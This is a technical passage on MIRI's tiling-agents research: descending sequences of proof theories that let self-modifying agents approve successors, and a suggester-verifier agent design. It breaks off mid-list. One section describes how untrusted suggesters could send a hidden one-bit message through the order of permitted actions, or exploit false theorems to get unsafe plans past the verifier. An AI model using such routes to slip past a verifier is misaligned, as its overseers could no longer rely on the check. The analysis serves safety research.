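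This definition doesn't collapse as ψ did. A program can satisfy ψ by being provably ψ instead of being safe, but a good program must accept the chocolate in every case. Still, "good" is not quite what the programmers wanted. Concluding that every later program will accept the chocolate requires assuming that the theory is sound, which the programmers can do but the program cannot. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because this adds a layer that the definition doesn't allow for. The post describes the solution as brittle.

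### Why not ask for a proof with every change?

In a LessWrong discussion, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification thought all this was unnecessary. One could let the AI change how it chooses actions only if each change comes with a proof that it is safe. This would rule out safe changes that can't be proved safe, but the student didn't think that was much of a restriction, because the AI can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it might sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every possible transition between groups, which would make checking the change routine.

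Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from the requirement that every change come with a proof. The student believed that an AI built this way would be safe, presumably because a change that is provably safe is safe. The difficulty is that the AI's makers would be relying on this principle, but the AI they built can't use it to argue that a successor built the same way is safe. This difficulty is separate from the fact that some safe changes lack proofs.

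The student's checks would work for changes whose effects the AI can follow in detail. Fallenstein doubted that they would work for a chain of a million programs, each written by the one before, when the last uses design principles that the first can't understand. The first program has to infer that the millionth is safe because safe programs built it, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that inference.

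The student's other complaint, that nobody had produced a concrete example of the obstacle in a realistic system, is harder to answer. Experience with program analysis also seemed to be evidence against it. Fallenstein could offer only toy models of self-rewriting AI, because Fallenstein didn't know how to write down a real AI at all. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the paper allowed that people who can build such an AI might resolve the problem as a side effect of something else. Fallenstein's reply explains why asking for proofs leads to the obstacle once a parent has to rely on its offspring's reasoning, but it remains an open question how much a real AI would need to rely on that reasoning.

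### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff drew up four requirements for a satisfactory solution.

**Every agent in the line should trust the same base theory, which should be at least as strong as PA.** The tower fails this requirement at the bottom, where the last agent reasons in T and does not trust even T. The plain descending sequence would have met it if it had been consistent.

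**An agent that believes φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on should also believe "for all x, φ(x)".** PA does not meet this requirement, because it proves each case of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. An agent that reasons in a single consistent theory of this kind can meet the requirement only for some statements, for the same reason that Weaver's machine could not always pass from the cases to the general statement.

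**An agent should trust its own code.** If it reads its own program, it should be able to conclude that whatever the program does will lead to "∅ or G". Its programmers presumably concluded this before they switched it on, and Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to be able to justify a successor with the same argument that justified the agent. An agent at level 7 of the tower can reach this conclusion about a copy of itself at level 6, but not about its own program.

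**Inner and outer provers should count equally.** When A1 reasons about A0, A1 is the outer prover and A0 is the inner one, whose proofs appear only inside the box. If both use the same theory, A1 should treat a proof the same way whichever of them found it. Weaver's machine does not meet this requirement, because it has to check its assistant's proof line by line before it may act.

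## The 2013 descending sequence of theories: consistent but unsound

Herreshoff repaired the plain descending sequence by making each theory's trust in the next conditional.

### A condition on trust

The condition at step n is a sentence ψ(n):

n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF.

Call the new theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and let □ₙφ now mean "Wₙ proves φ". Wₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ with one free variable, the axiom

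ψ(n) → for every x, (□ₙ₊₁ φ(x) → φ(x)).

So Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁ on condition that ψ(n) holds. The theories' indices increase from parent to offspring, while the agents' indices decrease. If the parent A1 reasons in W₀, its offspring A0 reasons in W₁.

Checking ψ(n) for a given n means decoding n into a string of symbols and seeing whether the string is a ZF proof of 0 = 1, which always takes a finite time. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the string is never such a proof, and writing out the check gives a proof of ψ(n) in PA. Wₙ contains PA, so it also proves ψ(n), and can therefore prove the whole soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁ without that condition. This schema is the premise that A1 lacked. A1 can now approve A0, A0 can approve an offspring that reasons in W₂, and the approvals can continue indefinitely because the sequence has no last theory.

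The sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", however, means that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything about numbers that PA proves, so if PA proved this sentence, ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

This gap blocks the argument against the plain sequence, which needs PA to prove that every theory proves the next one consistent. The axioms of Wₙ give only "if ψ(n), then Wₙ₊₁ is consistent", and PA cannot prove for all n at once that Wₙ proves ψ(n). Without that step, the argument doesn't establish the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

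Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* shows, for a closely related sequence, that PA cannot prove by any route that every theory proves the next one trustworthy. The same reasoning applies here. If PA could prove this, the earlier argument would apply and W₀ would be inconsistent, so a proof that W₀ is consistent also shows that PA cannot prove it.

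### What happens if ZF is inconsistent

The consistency proof starts with the case where ZF is inconsistent, which almost nobody expects. If the smallest number coding a contradiction is 3 (a real code would be enormously larger), then ψ(0), ψ(1) and ψ(2) are true and ψ(3) is false.

Every axiom that W₃ adds to PA begins with "if ψ(3)". PA refutes ψ(3) by calculation, so it already proves all these axioms, and W₃ has exactly the theorems of PA. The theories before it follow one by one:

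- W₃ is equivalent to PA.
- W₂ is PA plus the soundness schema of PA, or PA+1.
- W₁ is PA plus the soundness schema of PA+1, or PA+2.
- W₀ is PA+3.

In this case, an agent that starts in W₀ is on the third level of an ordinary tower. It can approve a successor, which can approve a second, which can approve a third. The third reasons in plain PA and cannot approve a successor. If the smallest code is m instead of 3, W₀ is PA+m.

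ψ(4) may be true, in which case W₄ trusts W₅, although W₃ uses neither theory. A comment under the post *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which applies the same device to definitions of truth, suggests the tidier condition that no number up to and including n codes a contradiction. If this condition fails for some n, it fails for every larger n, so all the later theories are plain PA. The change does not affect W₀.

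### The consistency proof

The first half of the proof is in ZF. Unlike arithmetic, ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, so in ZF we can separate the true lines of a proof in W₀ from the false ones.

Assume that ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. Suppose that W₀ proves 0 = 1. The proof is a finite list of lines ending in a false one, so it has a first false line. We need to check where that line could have come from.

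1. It does not follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, because those lines are all true and the rules lead from truths to truths.
2. It is not an axiom of PA, because those are true.
3. So it is one of the axioms about trust, "if ψ(0), then for every x, if W₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". For this to be false, there must be a number x for which W₁ really does prove φ(x) although φ(x) is false.

W₁ therefore has a proof with a false last line. For the same reasons, the first false line of that proof must be one of W₁'s axioms about trust, so W₂ also proves something false. Repeating the argument shows that every theory up to Wₘ proves something false. But ψ(m) is false, so the axioms of Wₘ that begin "if ψ(m)" are all true. The proof in Wₘ would then have a false last line but no first false line, which is impossible. So W₀ does not prove 0 = 1.

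ZF can carry out this whole argument, so ZF proves:

if ZF is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent.

Turned around, this is "if W₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

The second half of the argument takes place outside ZF. Suppose W₀ is inconsistent. Then there is an actual proof of 0 = 1 in W₀, and ZF can verify it line by line. So ZF proves that W₀ is inconsistent, and from the sentence above it proves that ZF is consistent. But if ZF proves its own consistency, ZF is inconsistent. Hence, if ZF is consistent, so is W₀.

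The later theories need no separate consistency proof. As in the tower, each theory proves everything that the theory it trusts proves, so a contradiction in any of them would also be a contradiction in W₀.

Fallenstein proves the first half using the collapse instead of a search for false lines. If ZFC is inconsistent, the first theory in the sequence is a level of a finite tower, and ZFC proves all such levels consistent. The comment under *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which credits the consistency proof to Jacob Hilton, adds that set theory can also formalise the second half. Set theory then proves that the first theory is consistent if set theory is inconsistent, and also if set theory is consistent, so it proves the first theory consistent without assuming either.

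ψ refers to a theory as strong as ZF because the proof would not work with PA. If ψ(n) meant only that n does not code a contradiction in PA, the first half of the proof would begin by assuming that PA is inconsistent, which would make every level of the tower over PA inconsistent too. ZF can prove that the tower is sound whether or not ZF itself is consistent.

### Whether the definition picks out one sequence

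The axioms of W₀ refer to provability in W₁, the axioms of W₁ refer to provability in W₂, and so on without end. Because each theory is defined in terms of the next, the sequence can't be built up from a starting point, as the tower can. A program that uses its own source code can list axioms that fit the definition, but it isn't obvious that two different programs of this kind would produce the same theories.

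Nisan Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, sets out a proof that they would. Will Sawin found it at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, with contributions from Fallenstein. The note treats the definition as an equation, whose solutions are those sequences of theories that PA can prove to fit it. Let W and V be two solutions, and let σ be the sentence "for every n, Wₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems". Now reason in PA:

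1. Suppose that PA proves σ.
2. Every Wₙ contains PA, so every Wₙ proves σ.
3. In Wₙ, then, "Wₙ₊₁ proves φ" and "Vₙ₊₁ proves φ" are interchangeable. The axioms of Vₙ differ from those of Wₙ only in having one phrase where the other has the second, so Wₙ proves all the axioms of Vₙ.
4. By the same argument, Vₙ proves all the axioms of Wₙ. So the two have the same theorems for every n, which is σ.

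So PA proves "if PA proves σ, then σ", and by Löb's theorem PA proves σ. Since PA is sound, σ is true. Löb's theorem here guarantees that the agent's theory is well defined, although the same theorem stops an agent from trusting itself.

The result gives a second proof that the plain sequence is inconsistent. Consider a sequence in which every theory has 0 = 1 as an axiom. Each theory proves everything, including the soundness schema of the next. Conversely, PA plus the soundness schema of an inconsistent theory is inconsistent, because the schema then implies every sentence. So this sequence solves the plain equation, and since the equation has only one solution, the plain sequence is this inconsistent one.

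Herreshoff's sequence is the only one that PA can prove fits the new definition. The sequence of inconsistent theories also fits if every ψ(n) is true, because the conditions then all drop away, but PA can't prove that it fits. At a number where ψ fails, the definition yields plain PA, which PA cannot prove to be inconsistent. PA would therefore have to prove that there are no such numbers, and it can't.

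### What each agent passes on

An agent in the tower eventually has a descendant that trusts nothing. In Herreshoff's sequence, every agent trusts PA, because Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁, which contains PA. This meets the first of the four requirements. Trusting PA also lets every agent prove Goodstein's theorem, which is provable in PA+1 but not in PA. Every Wₙ in fact contains all the finite levels of the tower over PA (PA+1, PA+2 and so on).

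Still, each theory is weaker than the one before. W₀ proves that W₁ is consistent, which W₁ itself does not prove. Although W₀ contains all the other theories, an agent using W₀ can approve offspring that use W₁ but not offspring that use W₀. In general, a theory should not be discarded just because a stronger one exists, since any consistent theory becomes stronger when one adds the axiom that it is consistent.

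Logicians often measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which gives one way to judge how much an offspring loses. Roughly, this is the smallest ordinal for which the theory cannot prove that every descending sequence from it ends. For PA it is ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Fallenstein applies this measure to the related sequence, and the argument works here too. Since Wₙ proves everything that Wₙ₊₁ proves, the ordinal never rises along the sequence. It can't fall infinitely often, because ordinals cannot descend forever. So from some point on, all the theories have the same ordinal, and an agent that starts there can have any number of generations of successors with equal strength in this sense, even though each generation still loses some theorems.

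The sequence does less well on two other requirements. An agent in Wₙ cannot conclude that its own program leads to "∅ or G", because this would require it to trust Wₙ. It can conclude this only about a copy whose theory is one step later in the sequence. For the same reason, the agent cannot treat inner and outer proofs equally. Weaver's machine, reasoning in Wₙ, could act on its assistant's report if the assistant worked in Wₙ₊₁, but would still have to check every line if the assistant worked in Wₙ.

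The remaining requirement is that an agent that believes φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on should also believe "for all x, φ(x)". PA sometimes fails to prove a true generalisation of this kind, and W₀ violates the requirement more seriously.

### The false theorem

Let Con(ZF) stand for "for every n, ψ(n)", and let Wₙ* be Wₙ with this sentence added as an axiom. The added axiom implies every ψ(n), so the conditions no longer keep the old argument from applying to the sequence.

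To see this, note first that Wₙ* proves that Wₙ₊₁* is consistent. Wₙ* has ψ(n), so it trusts Wₙ₊₁. If Wₙ₊₁* were inconsistent, Wₙ₊₁ would prove that Con(ZF) is false, and Wₙ* would have to agree. But Con(ZF) is one of its axioms. PA can follow this reasoning for all n together, because the same axiom does the work every time. So the argument against the plain sequence applies here, and every Wₙ* is inconsistent. In particular, W₀ together with Con(ZF) leads to a contradiction. W₀ therefore proves that Con(ZF) is false:

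W₀ ⊢ there is an n such that n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF.

Every later theory proves this too. If ZF is consistent, the theorem is false, so none of the theories is sound.

A shorter argument for the same result relies on W₀ and W₁ looking like the same theory under two names once all the conditions hold, so that trust in W₁ amounts to trust in oneself. Unlike the longer argument, this one requires PA to prove that every proof in W₀ corresponds to a proof in W₁, although the two theories have different axioms.

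W₀ also proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance. So it proves, for each number, that the number doesn't code a contradiction in ZF, and it also proves that some number does. These theorems are consistent because no finite set of them is contradictory. W₀ has a model in which a nonstandard number serves as the code. PA plus the false axiom "M halts" has the same property, but someone added that falsehood deliberately, while the one in W₀ follows from what each theory assumes about the next.

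We can look for the source of the error as in the consistency proof, by finding the first false line in W₀'s proof that ZF is inconsistent. That line must be an axiom for trusting W₁'s proofs, so W₁ proves something false. The first false line of that proof is an axiom for trusting W₂'s proofs, and so on. When ZF was assumed to be inconsistent, the search stopped at Wₘ. Here it never stops. Each theory's error comes from the next theory, so the error doesn't start in any of them.

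An agent that reasons in W₀ can apply the theorem to its own descendants. It can conclude that there is a first number m at which ψ fails, that Wₘ is only PA, and that the agent in generation m will be unable to approve a successor. So it believes that its line of descendants will end, although the line can in fact go on forever. For any particular generation, such as the tenth or the billionth, it can also prove that the line does not end there, but it still expects an end at some later one.

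The false theorem gives another reason, besides Fallenstein's argument, why the theories have equal strength from W₀ onwards. Suppose we take any computable ordering of the natural numbers with no infinite descent, and delete every number from the first code of a contradiction in ZF upwards. No such code exists, so this deletes nothing. But every Wₙ proves that there is one, so it proves that only finitely many numbers remain and that the ordering therefore has no infinite descent. Every Wₙ can do this for every such ordering, so all of them have the same proof-theoretic ordinal. The same method also works on an ordering that does descend forever, so this equality comes from the theories proving too much.

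### Whether the false belief does harm

The agent's false belief is harmless in several practical respects. The agent never meets a contradiction in ZF and never makes a wrong prediction about a particular generation. Its belief that the line will end does not stop it from building. The criterion of action requires only "∅ or G", so an agent that can no longer approve successors can still satisfy it by doing nothing. In the register puzzle, the agent is as safe as before because consistency is enough.

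With other goals, the unsoundness can do harm. Let G be "the alarm is eventually switched off" and ∅ be "the alarm never goes off". An agent could set off the alarm and connect it to a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and switches the alarm off when it finds one. W₀ proves that the search will succeed, so it proves that this action leads to G, and the criterion permits it. The alarm then rings forever, and neither ∅ nor G is true. The criterion doesn't force the agent to choose this plan, but it fails to ensure that every permitted action is safe, which was the purpose of requiring a proof.

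The belief also makes it harder for an agent to approve useful successors. In their treatment of sensors, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had A1 reason in ZF. An agent in W₀ has no reason to approve an offspring that does so, even though the agent's programmers trust ZF. The agent believes that ZF is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, so it believes that an offspring acting on proofs in ZF may do anything.

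ψ does not have to mention ZF. Fallenstein remarks that in the related sequence, ψ(n) can instead say that n does not code a contradiction in the sequence's own first theory. This simplifies the consistency proof, because if the first theory were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to some finite level of the tower, and those levels are consistent. In Herreshoff's sequence, however, W₀ would then prove its own inconsistency instead of ZF's, which is still false, and the agent would act on proofs in a theory that it believes proves everything.

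Fallenstein calls it unfortunate that the theories are unsound, and the alarm shows why this matters. The case for proof over testing relied on true axioms, but not all of W₀'s axioms are true. Still, the sequence shows that the Löbian obstacle alone doesn't rule out an endless line of trusting successors. The abstract in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* makes a similarly limited claim. It describes technical methods that make it possible to avoid the obstacle, but the underlying puzzles of rational coherence as "only partially addressed". Parametric polymorphism, another technique in the 2013 paper, gives all the successors the same sound theory.

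Applying the device to truth instead of proof produces a defect close to Herreshoff's. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes an endless list of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences that use only later predicates, again on condition that ψ(n) holds. The post then considers a list of sentences, each of which asserts that all the later ones are false (a puzzle known as Yablo's paradox). If one of them is true, all the later ones are false. But then the next one is true, because all those after it are false, and this is a contradiction. The theory can therefore refute every sentence on the list. From outside the theory, however, we can see that if they are all false, what each of them asserts is correct. The theory is therefore unsound, and it would be inconsistent if it could draw this last conclusion itself. The post only sketches the construction and leaves some of the details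 unchecked.

No choice of ψ would have made Herreshoff's theories sound. A theorem from the December 2013 workshop shows that every computable sequence in which each theory proves the full soundness schema of the next is unsound. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a sharper result, in which a property weaker than soundness is enough for a similar impossibility.

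## December 2013: a sound descending sequence and the goals it can serve

MIRI held its sixth workshop on logic, probability and reflection from 14 to 20 December 2013. According to Fallenstein's post *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, the participants wrote up their results in rough form during the workshop and in the days after it, because results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the seven notes they produced. The participants showed that no choice of ψ could make Herreshoff's sequence sound, and they found a sound sequence in which the theories trust one another less.

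### Full trust makes every theory unsound

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved the negative result with Fallenstein. Suppose R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are an infinite sequence of theories that contain PA, and each Rₙ proves the whole soundness schema of Rₙ₊₁. Then all of these theories have only nonstandard models. The ordinary numbers do not satisfy the axioms of any of them, so all of them are unsound.

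The idea came from thinking about agents whose goal is to press a button at least once, at any time. Imagine one agent in each generation, with the agent in generation n reasoning in Rₙ. If Rₙ proves that some later agent will press the button, the agent leaves it alone. Otherwise, it presses the button itself. Let press(n) mean "the agent in generation n presses the button", and let later(n) mean "there is an m greater than n such that press(m)". The agents' rule is:

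press(n) ↔ Rₙ does not prove later(n).

This defines press in terms of itself, but the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for which PA proves the equivalence. (A real agent could not always follow the rule, because no finite search shows that a proof doesn't exist. The argument needs only the formula.)

Now reason in Rₙ about the agent in generation n+1:

1. If this agent presses the button, later(n) is true.
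2. If it doesn't, then by the rule Rₙ₊₁ proves later(n+1).
3. Rₙ trusts Rₙ₊₁, so later(n+1) is true, and some agent after generation n+1 presses the button. That agent also comes after generation n, so later(n) is true in this case as well.

So for every n, Rₙ proves later(n). By the rule, no agent then ever presses the button, so later(n) is false for every n. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves a statement that is false of the ordinary numbers.

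The proof assumes that a single formula of arithmetic can express what each theory in the sequence proves, because press(n) contains the phrase "Rₙ proves" with n as a variable. This is possible whenever one program can list the axioms of Rₙ for any given n. The proof does not apply to a sequence that is too complicated for arithmetic to define, even if each theory in it is simple on its own. Agents can make little use of this exception, because an agent has to work out which theory its offspring will use. The exception matters more to logicians, and Łełyk and Walsh study how limits of this kind depend on the way a sequence is presented.

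The proof uses the soundness schema only for the sentence later(n+1), which means that something will happen at an unspecified later point. Rₙ has to prove that if Rₙ₊₁ proves later(n+1), then later(n+1) is true. A sequence might therefore be sound if no theory in it includes the schema for sentences of this kind.

### A sequence that trusts only consistency

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found such a sequence, which Fallenstein wrote up in one of the seven notes. Call its theories C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. The condition ψ(n) is the same as before, except that it now refers to ZFC instead of ZF, so it says that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. Each Cₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

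ψ(n) → Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Herreshoff's Wₙ assumes that every theorem of the next theory is true, whereas Cₙ assumes only that the next theory is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by calculation, so Cₙ proves outright that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The condition is still necessary, because the argument against the plain descending sequence also applies when each theory asserts only that the next is consistent. A theory that asserts its own consistency is the special case where every theory on the list is the same, so Stiennon obtains Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a corollary of the uniqueness theorem.

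The proof that the new theories are consistent has two halves, like the proof for Herreshoff's sequence. The first half takes place in ZFC. If ZFC is inconsistent, there is a smallest number m that codes a contradiction in it. As before, Cₘ is then equivalent to PA. But Cₘ₋₁ is now equivalent to PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, Cₘ₋₂ is equivalent to PA plus the axiom that Cₘ₋₁ is consistent, and so on down to C₀.

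ZFC proves that PA is sound, so each axiom added in turn is true, and all the theories in this finite list are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then C₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if C₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

The second half is the same as for Herreshoff's sequence. If C₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC cannot do. So if ZFC is consistent, C₀ is too.

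A contradiction in any later theory would again imply one in C₀, because if Cₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Cₙ would prove both that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is not.

The consistency of these theories implies that they are also sound. Cₙ is PA plus the axiom that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds. Since Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, this axiom is true, so everything Cₙ proves is true. The same argument fails for Herreshoff's theories because their extra axioms are statements that what the next theory proves is true, and this doesn't follow from its consistency.

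Herreshoff's W₀ falsely proves that ZF is inconsistent, but the argument that shows this fails for the new theories. With the axiom "ZF is consistent" added to every Wₙ, each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent, because if Wₙ₊₁ proved that ZF is inconsistent, Wₙ would prove it too. Cₙ doesn't have to prove that ZFC is inconsistent when Cₙ₊₁ does, because "ZFC is inconsistent" is a Σ1 statement, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement.

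An agent that reasons in C₀ therefore does not believe that ZFC is inconsistent. It can't prove that ZFC is consistent either, because the second half of the consistency proof works in PA, so C₀ would then prove its own consistency. The agent also has more accurate beliefs about its descendants than an agent that reasons in W₀. Both can prove, for any particular generation, that its agent will be able to approve a successor. But the agent in W₀ believes that its line will end at some point, while the agent in C₀ leaves open whether it will.

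Fallenstein remarks on a variant in which ψ(n) refers to contradictions in C₀ instead of ZFC. C₀ remains sound in this variant, and to accept the whole sequence, one needs to believe only in the consistency of the theories built by starting with PA and adding, at each step, the axiom that the theory so far is consistent.

### From consistency to trust in Π1 statements

Approving an offspring seems to require more than knowing that its theory is consistent, because the parent needs the offspring's theorems to be true. For Π1 statements, however, consistency is enough. Let φ(x) be the statement "for every k, P(x, k)", where a computation can check P(x, k) for any given x and k. Then Cₙ proves:

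for every x, if Cₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

This is the soundness schema restricted to Π1 statements. The proof inside Cₙ runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Cₙ₊₁ proves φ(x) but φ(x) is false.
2. Since φ(x) is false, there is a number k for which P(x, k) fails.
3. Writing out the calculation for x and k gives a proof in PA that P(x, k) fails, and therefore that φ(x) is false.
4. Cₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it also proves that φ(x) is false.
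5. Cₙ₊₁ therefore proves both φ(x) and its negation, which makes it inconsistent. But Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, so the supposition in step 1 was wrong.

PA can justify step 3 for all x and k at once, so the parent doesn't need to know which theorem its offspring will prove.

The argument fails at step 2 if φ(x) is a Σ1 statement, because no single number k shows that such a statement is false. Cₙ₊₁ is sound, so it never proves a false Σ1 statement, but Cₙ can prove only that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

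Suppose A1 reasons in C₀ and its offspring A0 reasons in C₁. The 2013 argument requires A1 to trust A0's theory only about conditionals of the form does(b) → (∅ or G), where b is any action. If C₁ proves such a conditional, A1 must conclude that it is true. The restricted schema allows this inference if the conditional is a Π1 statement.

Fallenstein's note gives conditions that guarantee this for the simpler conditional does(b) → G. The goal G must be Π1, and a bounded calculation must be able to settle whether A0 performs b. If G is "for every k, P(k)", the conditional is then equivalent to "for every k, if A0 performs b, then P(k)", and a computation can check each case. The default outcome causes no difficulty if it is also Π1, because "∅ or G" is then equivalent to a Π1 statement. In the register puzzle, for example, one can check whether the registers are untouched.

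The rest of the 2013 argument applies unchanged. In the same way, A0 can approve an offspring that reasons in C₂, and so on without end.

### Goals that qualify and goals that do not

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen in it before any given time, then a finite calculation can settle whether the world survives until time t. The goal is that the world survives until t for every t, which is a Π1 statement. If the goal fails, it fails at a definite time, and a finite calculation up to that time shows the failure. Fallenstein and Soares give a similar example. They consider the sequence more promising than the tower because it lets an agent justify an indefinite series of rewrites.

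"The button is eventually pressed" is a Σ1 statement, because it says that there is a time t at which someone presses the button. Nothing that happens by a given time can refute it, because someone may still press the button later. Suppose A0 proves in C₁ that starting a certain machine will lead to the button being pressed. The proof is correct, because C₁ is sound. But A1 knows only that C₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory can prove that someone will press the button when nobody ever does, so A1 can't rely on this proof to approve A0.

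A deadline can turn an unsuitable goal into a suitable one. "Someone presses the button within a thousand years" is suitable because one can check it by calculating what happens in those thousand years. "Whenever the alarm goes off, someone switches it off within an hour" is also suitable, since a single alarm that rings for longer would refute it. Without the one-hour limit, this goal would not be suitable. The drawback of a deadline is that an agent may have to reject a plan that would succeed a little too late. Fallenstein and Soares also extend the method to agents that add up utility over time and give less weight to later utility.

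The restriction to Π1 goals makes it less clear what soundness adds. Herreshoff's theories are also consistent, so an agent in W₀ with a Π1 goal takes only actions that really lead to "∅ or G". A parent could even approve an offspring whose theory is unsound. C₀ proves that PA plus "M halts" is consistent, so an agent in C₀ can approve an offspring that reasons in this theory and has a Π1 goal. All the offspring's actions will be safe, even though it falsely believes that M halts. But M halts only if it finds a contradiction in PA, so the offspring believes that PA is inconsistent. It therefore can't prove that any theory containing PA is consistent, and it can't approve a successor of its own by this method.

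Soundness matters for goals that are not Π1. If the goal is that the alarm is eventually switched off, with no deadline, an agent in W₀ may set off the alarm and rely on a machine that never switches it off. It may also approve successors that do the same. An agent in C₀ never makes this mistake, because everything it proves is true. It can act on its own proofs about the alarm, but it can't approve a successor that would act on such proofs, even though the successor's theory is sound. Armstrong and Fallenstein's theorem shows that no computable sequence can combine soundness with full trust in successors.

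### How much the successors lose

As in Herreshoff's sequence, each theory proves everything that the next one proves. This is less obvious here because Cₙ proves the soundness of Cₙ₊₁ only for Π1 statements. The extra axiom of Cₙ₊₁ is that if ψ(n+1) holds, then no number codes a contradiction in Cₙ₊₂. This is a Π1 statement, so Cₙ proves it, along with all the other axioms of Cₙ₊₁. Cₙ also proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Cₙ₊₁ cannot prove, so every offspring can prove less than its parent.

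The proof-theoretic ordinal therefore never rises along the sequence, and since ordinals can't fall forever, it stays the same from some generation onwards. This argument doesn't establish which generation or which ordinal. Fallenstein calls it an "obvious conjecture" that every Cₙ has the ordinal ε₀, the same as PA, but notes that there had been no time to check this.

The conjecture holds for the measure described earlier, which is based on the orderings that a theory can prove to have no infinite descent. Let F be the extra axiom of Cₙ, which is a true Π1 statement, and suppose that PA plus F proves that some computable ordering of the natural numbers has no infinite descent. Now shorten this ordering by keeping only the numbers smaller than every counterexample to F. PA alone can prove that the shortened ordering has no infinite descent, because if F holds, nothing is removed and the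 original proof applies, and if F fails, only finitely many numbers remain. Since F is true, the shortened ordering is the same as the original, so PA can already prove that an ordering of this length has no infinite descent. Adding F therefore does not raise the ordinal above ε₀, and the strength of the theories, measured in this way, never falls.

Every Wₙ in Herreshoff's sequence trusts PA completely and so proves Goodstein's theorem, but no Cₙ can prove it. Cₙ trusts PA only about Π1 statements, and the theorem's claim for each starting number, that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0 at some step, is Σ1. Adding a true Π1 axiom to PA is never enough to prove the theorem. The programmers could make it provable by building the sequence of agents on PA+1 instead of PA, and the proofs of consistency and soundness would still work. However, each agent would still trust its offspring's theory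 only about Π1 statements.

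## The suggester-verifier design, 2013 to 2014

The descending sequences determine which theory each agent may reason in, but not how the agent finds its proofs. Under the 2013 criterion of action, an agent that searches badly misses opportunities but never acts without a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this fact to divide the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action and a proof that the action meets the criterion. The verifier checks the proof, and the agent acts only if the proof is valid.

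### What A1 has to know about the suggester

Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can take insight, luck or a huge amount of computing. The verifier checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, and that the last line is the required sentence about the proposed action. A short program can do this, however clever the suggester is.

A1's argument for building A0 starts from the fact that, by design, A0 performs an action b only if T0 proves that b leads to "∅ or G". In a divided agent, the verifier alone guarantees this, so A1 doesn't need to know how the suggester works, how intelligent it is or what it is trying to achieve. A1 only has to prove that the suggester cannot move A0's motors or tamper with the verifier, so that its proposals are its only influence on what A0 does.

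Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the point by supposing that humans whom A1 does not trust write the suggester's proposals. A1 cannot predict what they will propose or prove anything about their motives, but it can still approve A0 by the same proof as before.

In the register puzzle, for example, these people might want A0 to write 3 and 3, which would lose 1,000 dollars. If T0 is sound, no valid proof supports that proposal. If they refuse to cooperate, the registers stay untouched, which is the default outcome. To get A0 to write anything, they have to propose a pair that earns 20 dollars.

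The verifier enforces only the criterion. Both "2 and 6" and "6 and 2" solve the puzzle, so the people could use the order to send a one-bit message to somebody outside. If G mentions only the payment, the verifier will not stop them. They can also choose whichever permitted action suits them best, which is harmless only if G covers everything the builders care about.

An untrusted suggester also makes soundness more important. An agent that reasons in Herreshoff's W₀ might never use the false theorem behind the alarm plan if its suggester is well-meaning, but a hostile suggester would look for such false theorems.

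The suggester does less damage by withholding a proof. In the deterministic model of 2013, the agent loses an opportunity, but withholding a proof cannot get a bad action past the verifier. Selective proposals can do harm, however, when the agent is uncertain about the world.

### The 2014 algorithm

Fallenstein and Soares built a complete agent around this division in a paper that the artificial general intelligence conference AGI-14 accepted in May 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014). They started from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the environment contains the agent and determines which program it will run next. Unlike AIXI, which assumes that its future versions will choose actions that maximize expected utility, an agent in this framework has to establish that its future versions will behave well.

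Fallenstein and Soares reduce this framework to a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and performs one action a, each from a finite set. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation. An action includes the agent's outward movements and the internal state it leaves itself in, including the policy it will follow next. Rewriting its code and leaving it unchanged are therefore both ordinary actions.

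The suggester-verifier design replaces the yes-or-no goal G with EU(o, a), the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of performing action a after observing o. The definition of EU contains nearly all of the agent's model of the environment, including its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The agent never has to calculate EU(o, a). It only needs a definition in the language of set theory, because it may be possible to prove from that definition that one action is at least as good as another without knowing the expected utility of either.

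The agent also has a fallback policy f, which supplies a default action f(o) for every observation. It then works as follows:

1. The agent makes an observation o.
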